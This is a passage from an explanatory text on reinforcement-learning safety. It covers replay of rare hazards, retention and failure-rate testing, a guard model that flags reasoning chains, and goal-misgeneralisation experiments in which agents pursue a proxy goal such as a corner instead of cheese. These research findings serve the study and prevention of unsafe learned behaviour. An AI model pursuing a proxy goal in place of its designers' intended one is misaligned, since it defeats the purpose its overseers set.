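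Requiring two marks in a row makes false alarms much less common. If the guard model wrongly marks 1% of positions, independently of one another, a safe chain of 1,000 positions will almost certainly contain at least one mark but has only about a 9% chance of containing two in a row. The guard model has to run on every chain of reasoning, which adds to the compute needed for training. It also can't supply examples of kinds of harm it doesn't recognise, so the main model wouldn't be trained to recover from them.

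## Checking that rare dangerous states were found and learned

Even with a well-designed priority rule, an agent can finish training unable to respond safely to a hazard. It may never encounter the hazard, the buffer may discard the experience too soon, or the agent may learn the safe response and later forget it. Average return at the end of training can look the same in all these cases, so a designer has to check for each one separately.

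| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Did the agent meet the hazard? | Visits to hazardous states or levels, and failures there |
| Did the buffer hold it? | Number and age of hazard examples in the buffer, at regular intervals |
| Did training draw it? | Replays per hazard example, divided by the average for all stored items |
| Did it carry weight after correction? | Total importance weight, and the size of the updates after clipping |
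| Did the agent keep the safe response? | Failure rate from fixed states just before the hazard, until training ends |

The first four measurements require a label marking the hazard. A simulator can usually derive this label from the level's settings, such as grip below a certain value, without showing it to the agent.

### Meeting the hazard

If an event has probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This reaches 95% at about n = 3/p.

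Suppose 1 level in 10,000 is icy and the agent crashes on 1 in 100 of its attempts there. It will crash on ice once in a million episodes on average, so it needs about 3 million episodes to have a 95% chance of doing so at least once. It needs only about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of meeting an icy level. After 30,000 episodes, a log of visits would probably show that the agent has met ice, but there is a 97% chance that it hasn't yet crashed there. The designer should therefore log visits and failures separately.

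If the designer can start the simulator on icy levels directly, about 300 episodes give the same 95% chance of seeing a crash.

### Holding and drawing it

New transitions usually overwrite the oldest ones in the buffer, as *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes. If a crash happens once in 10 million steps, a buffer of 1 million transitions therefore has only about a 10% chance of holding one at any given time. In a run of 50 million steps, the agent would crash about five times, but the buffer would contain no crashes for about nine tenths of the run.

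A buffer of 10 million transitions would raise the 10% to 63%, but it would hold older data. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) calculates that the oldest transition in a standard buffer of 1 million comes from a policy 250,000 updates old. At the same update rate, the oldest transition in a buffer ten times larger would come from a policy 2.5 million updates old. In the paper's experiments, larger buffers consistently improved performance, but performance also generally improved when the oldest policy was more recent.

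Buffers for language models can discard data much sooner. By default, the method in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) removes any response more than 10 training steps old. If the model gives a certain dangerous response once in 1,000 steps, the buffer holds an example about 1% of the time.

A stored example may also go unused. Schaul and colleagues noticed that some transitions left the buffer without being replayed. They suggest counting each transition's replays as a rough sign of its usefulness, but the count has to be compared with the average. Their Atari agents made one update every four steps and replayed each transition 8 times on average. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that leading agents now commonly make four or more updates per step. With batches of 32, that means an average of at least 128 replays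 per transition. Forty replays of a crash would be five times the average for the Atari agents but less than a third of the average for the newer ones.

*Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), a study of replay for language models, tracks lifetime replay counts, the age of replayed items and their cumulative exposure in training. Its method rejects stored items that no longer fit the current policy, older ones more often. With such a filter, a hazard example can be in the buffer but not eligible for replay, so the log should include rejections.

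For levels, the designer should count only the episodes on which the agent trains. Robust PLR does not train the agent during visits to new levels, so meeting a hazard there does not count as practice.

### Weight after correction

A transition can be replayed many times and still have little effect on learning. If the average transition in the earlier buffer of 100,000 is replayed 8 times, PER replays each crash about 98 times, assuming its error stays at 10. After importance-sampling correction, those 98 replays have as much influence as about 36 uniform replays at β = 0.4, and only 8 at β = 1.

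If the program clips errors to 1 in the update but not in the priorities, each crash update shrinks by a further factor of ten. At β = 1, the 98 replays then add up to less than one unclipped update at uniform weight. The designer should therefore log the update that reaches the network and check whether the critic's estimate for the state before the crash has changed.

### Keeping the safe response

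*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) introduces a simple test of forgetting called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so standing higher earns more, but going past either edge ends the episode in a fall.

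A Deep Q-Network quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with further training its policy collapsed to always moving right, and it fell off the top. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the forgetting described earlier, since a safe agent stops producing examples of falls. A larger penalty doesn't help once those examples have left the buffer. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling the catastrophic states more often, but the resulting agent did no better than the ordinary one. Replaying crashes frequently therefore doesn't prove that an agent will keep avoiding them.

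Their own remedy trains a second network to predict whether a catastrophe is only a few steps away, and subtracts a penalty from the critic's target when the prediction is high. Half of the second network's training examples come from a buffer of danger states that are never discarded. On Adventure Seeker, every agent with this addition stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, however, such agents scored higher than the ordinary agent but lost lives about as often.

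To test retention, the designer should freeze the policy and run it from states shortly before the hazard, then repeat the test after the last example of the hazard has left the buffer. If the last crash happened at step 5 million and the buffer holds 1 million transitions, a test at 5.5 million shows whether the agent has learned from the crash. Tests at 7 million and at the end of training show whether it has kept what it learned. RARE's evaluation stages make similar measurements for the states in its archive.

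The starting states must leave the agent time to act. When Lipton and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, a warning 5 steps before the fall was often too late, so they moved it to 20 steps before. The test should also record progress on the task, because an agent that never moves would pass most tests that only check for crashes.

### What a clean test proves

Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, give the exact calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

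p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 test episodes without a failure, the bound is 0.0998%, or about 1 in 1,000. The shortcut 3/n gives almost the same answer. Drug-safety regulation relies on this shortcut for unobserved side effects, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. One failure in the 3,000 episodes would raise the bound to 0.16%.

A failure-rate bound of 1 in 1,000 is weak for a rare hazard. Suppose the agent crashes every time it meets ice, and 1 level in 10,000 is icy. A test of 3,000 random episodes has a 74% chance of including no ice, so the agent will probably pass without having learned to handle ice. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in a million would take 3 million clean episodes.

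The calculation also assumes one fixed policy and levels drawn from the deployment mix. Suppose a designer tests 20 saved versions of an agent, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, on 3,000 episodes each. There is a 64% chance that at least one version fails in none of its episodes. If the designer picks that version because it had no failures, the bound no longer holds, and the chosen version needs a new test.

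### From training failures to deployment rates

The failure rate in a training log is measured on the levels that the curriculum chose. Suppose PLR replays icy levels in 30% of episodes and the agent crashes on 1% of its attempts there. The log would show 3 crashes per 1,000 episodes, while the rate in deployment, where 1 level in 10,000 is icy, would be 1 in a million. If the curriculum has dropped icy levels, the log may show no crashes however badly the agent drives on ice. The log also includes failures from random exploration, which the finished agent wouldn't have, and failures from earlier versions of the policy. The share of crashes in PER's batches is even less informative, since it counts replays of old events.

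Testing the finished policy on each type of level and weighting the results by the deployment mix gives a better estimate. If 300 tests on ice produce no crashes, the crash rate there is below about 1%, so if ice makes up 1 in 10,000 of the mix, it adds at most 1 in a million to the overall rate. But after 3,000 tests without a crash on ordinary roads, the crash rate there could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, and ordinary roads make up nearly all of the mix. These tests can show that the agent handles ice reasonably well, but they leave the overall rate almost as uncertain as before.

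In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) reduce the number of tests by using a network to predict the chance of failure, f, from the starting conditions. The program draws a level from the true mix, accepts it with probability √f, and runs the agent only on accepted levels. It gives each failure a weight of 1/√f, averages over the accepted levels, and multiplies the result by the mean of √f over the true mix. The square root gives the lowest variance, by the same argument that gave the best replay probabilities earlier.

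Suppose f is 1% on icy levels and 1 in 100 million on the rest. The acceptance probabilities are then 0.1 and 0.0001, and about 9% of the accepted levels are icy. The test produces a crash about once in 1,100 runs instead of once in a million. Each crash on ice counts as 0.0011 of a crash, so the estimated crash rate is still 1 in a million. The program draws about 9,000 levels per run, but drawing and scoring a level takes far less time than simulating an episode.

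The final agent fails too rarely to supply examples for the failure predictor, so Uesato and colleagues train the predictor on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the median of their five simulated humanoid agents fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, while the median search using the predictor found one in 33. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 510,000 episodes with random testing and 15,000 with the predictor.

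They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random tests, 36 never fell, so those tests could not rank the 36 by robustness. Using tests guided by the predictor, they found a version more than three times as robust as the one random testing would select.

The method works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If the predictor mistakes levels with a new kind of hazard for ordinary ones, the program will rarely test them, and the estimate will usually be too low. In the example, one crash on such a level would count a thousand times as much as a crash on ice. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the number of episodes.

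A simpler search reran the agent from every starting condition that had caused a failure during training. It often found failures faster than random testing, but for one of the five humanoid agents it found none even though some remained. That agent had learned to handle the recorded cases but not others like them. A retention test should therefore include new icy bends as well as the ones in the training log.

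### Planting hazards and noise

These measurements can show that the agent rarely replayed a hazard, but not whether the priority rule failed to distinguish it from other kinds of event. To find out, the designer can place events of known types in the simulator and compare how often the agent replays each type during training.

| Planted event | Example | Desired replay |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable hazard | Icy bend where early braking prevents a crash | Often at first, then occasionally |
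| Noise | Sensor that jumps at random | No more often than average |
| Harmless difficulty | Confusing junction that only costs time | Less often than the hazard |
| Unavoidable crash | Collision that no driver could prevent | Rarely |

The planted noise should match the hazard in frequency and in the size of its initial TD error, so that PER replays the two equally often at first. Once the critic has learned the hazard and the hazard's error has fallen from 10 to 0.1, PER with α = 0.6 will replay each noisy transition about 16 times as often as each crash, because the noise's error stays near 10. A rule that can distinguish learnable danger from chance should favour the hazard from early in training.

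The designer should compare total replays as well as replays per transition. In the buffer of 100,000, PER replays each crash more often than each noisy transition, but the noisy transitions together still get far more replays than the crashes.

Precision and recall, which Bai and colleagues use to judge predictions of danger, are also useful for levels. *Recall* is the share of hazards that a score picks out, and *precision* is the share of its picks that are hazards. Suppose a buffer of 4,000 levels contains 20 planted hazards, and 12 of them are among the 100 highest-scoring levels. Recall is then 60% and precision is 12%. Choosing 100 levels at random would give 2.5% and 0.5% on average. Mead and colleagues' locked-door mazes provided a similar check, and the older regret estimates did badly on it.

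The designer should repeat the test with the hazard at several frequencies, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of levels, to find where the method stops working. Success with planted ice doesn't show that the method would find a kind of hazard nobody thought to plant.

### The goal-misgeneralisation experiments

The best available test of this kind concerns wrong goals rather than accidents. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designer intended. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether regret-based training prevents this by finding the rare levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

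They call the unintended goal a *proxy*. For the mouse described earlier, the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the top left corner. When the cheese is in that corner, any policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Such levels are *non-distinguishing*. On a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the proxy gets a return on the true goal that is more than C below the best possible.

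The theorem about rare levels described earlier applies here. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If distinguishing levels make up a share of training no larger than ε, one such policy pursues the proxy everywhere. If distinguishing levels make up a share b of deployment, that policy loses more than b × C on average, which is more than 0.5 when b = 1 and C = 0.5. The theorem shows only that training can end with such a policy.

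The guarantee described earlier covers every mix of levels, so minimax regret rules this out if the agent can see which level it is on. If the adversary doesn't find the worst levels, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the levels it does find fall short of them.

The experiments used three tasks on 13 by 13 grids. In the second task, the mouse has to reach the cheese, and the proxy is a dish that is usually in the same place as the cheese. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns rewards. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that collects keys for their own sake wastes time on keys it doesn't need.

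Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, robust PLR and ACCEL. These calculated regret using either the exact best return or an estimate of it, the highest return the agent had achieved on the level so far. All agents then played 256 distinguishing levels.

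| Task | Share at which randomisation succeeded | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL did worse than randomisation when it used the estimate |

ACCEL with the exact best return did well on all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 1 in 100,000. Robust PLR with the estimate was the least reliable regret-based method overall. Each of the other regret-based methods also failed once the distinguishing levels became rare enough.

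The researchers also measured *amplification*, how much more often each method selected distinguishing levels than random sampling would. Both regret-based methods amplified these levels in all three tasks, except in keys and chests when they used the estimate. If the mouse needs about 10% of its training levels to be distinguishing to learn the right goal, success when only 1% are distinguishing suggests roughly tenfold amplification. This is only a rough guide, because the methods also differ in which distinguishing levels they select.

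Amplification differed between the methods because ACCEL can edit one rare distinguishing level into many, and robust PLR can't. ACCEL did worse when the researchers made most edited levels revert to the ordinary type.

The estimate failed in keys and chests because the distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent was unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance. The highest return so far was therefore a poor estimate of the highest possible return. ACCEL was affected more than robust PLR, probably because it has more freedom to edit levels, so the biased estimates could skew its levels further.

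Longer training was not a substitute for selection. On the dish task, randomisation gradually learned the right goal at a share of 0.1% when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares it improved little, and even after 1.5 billion steps it did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million.

Selecting levels by low return instead of regret failed completely, as the earlier example of the collapsing bridge suggests. In the corner task, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were impossible to solve, compared with 18% of ordinary random levels. The resulting agents couldn't handle even ordinary levels.

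### Limits, and what carries over to hazards

The shares in the table depend on task details. In the dish task, the agent's input repeated the dish's position six times but gave the cheese's position only once, which made the proxy easier to learn. When both positions appeared once, even randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Some agents with good average scores still failed at certain cheese positions when the researchers tested 122 of them in the same maze.

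The experiments relied on the reward being correct on the rare levels and on the agent being able to train on them, but real reward functions are often least reliable in unusual cases. The agents could also see the whole maze. Beukman and colleagues found that when the important feature is hidden, the curriculum can keep choosing levels whose regret cannot be reduced by training.

A wrong goal also causes a different kind of harm from a physical hazard. The mouse that runs to the corner can navigate well, as its high scores on ordinary levels show, but it needs evidence about what to pursue. A driver on ice may know where to go but lack the skill to get there safely, so it needs practice.

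A wrong goal is also much easier to detect than a rare crash. An agent that always runs to the corner fails on nearly every level where the cheese is elsewhere, so if 1% of levels are like this, about 300 random episodes give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The driver that crashes on 1 in 100 attempts at a 1-in-10,000 level needs about 3 million episodes for the same chance. Its regret on ice is only a hundredth of the reward lost in a crash, and the estimate may miss even that if the agent doesn't crash while the program is scoring the level. However, a crash can carry a penalty large enough to give the level high regret despite its low failure rate, while missing the cheese loses at most 1.

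A designer can therefore learn little about ice from the 1% and 10% thresholds, but can reuse the experimental method. This means planting icy bends at a range of frequencies, measuring how much each method amplifies them, and comparing the estimated regret with an exact value from a planner. The final test should use many different icy bends and report the results for each, because an average could hide a failure at one of them.
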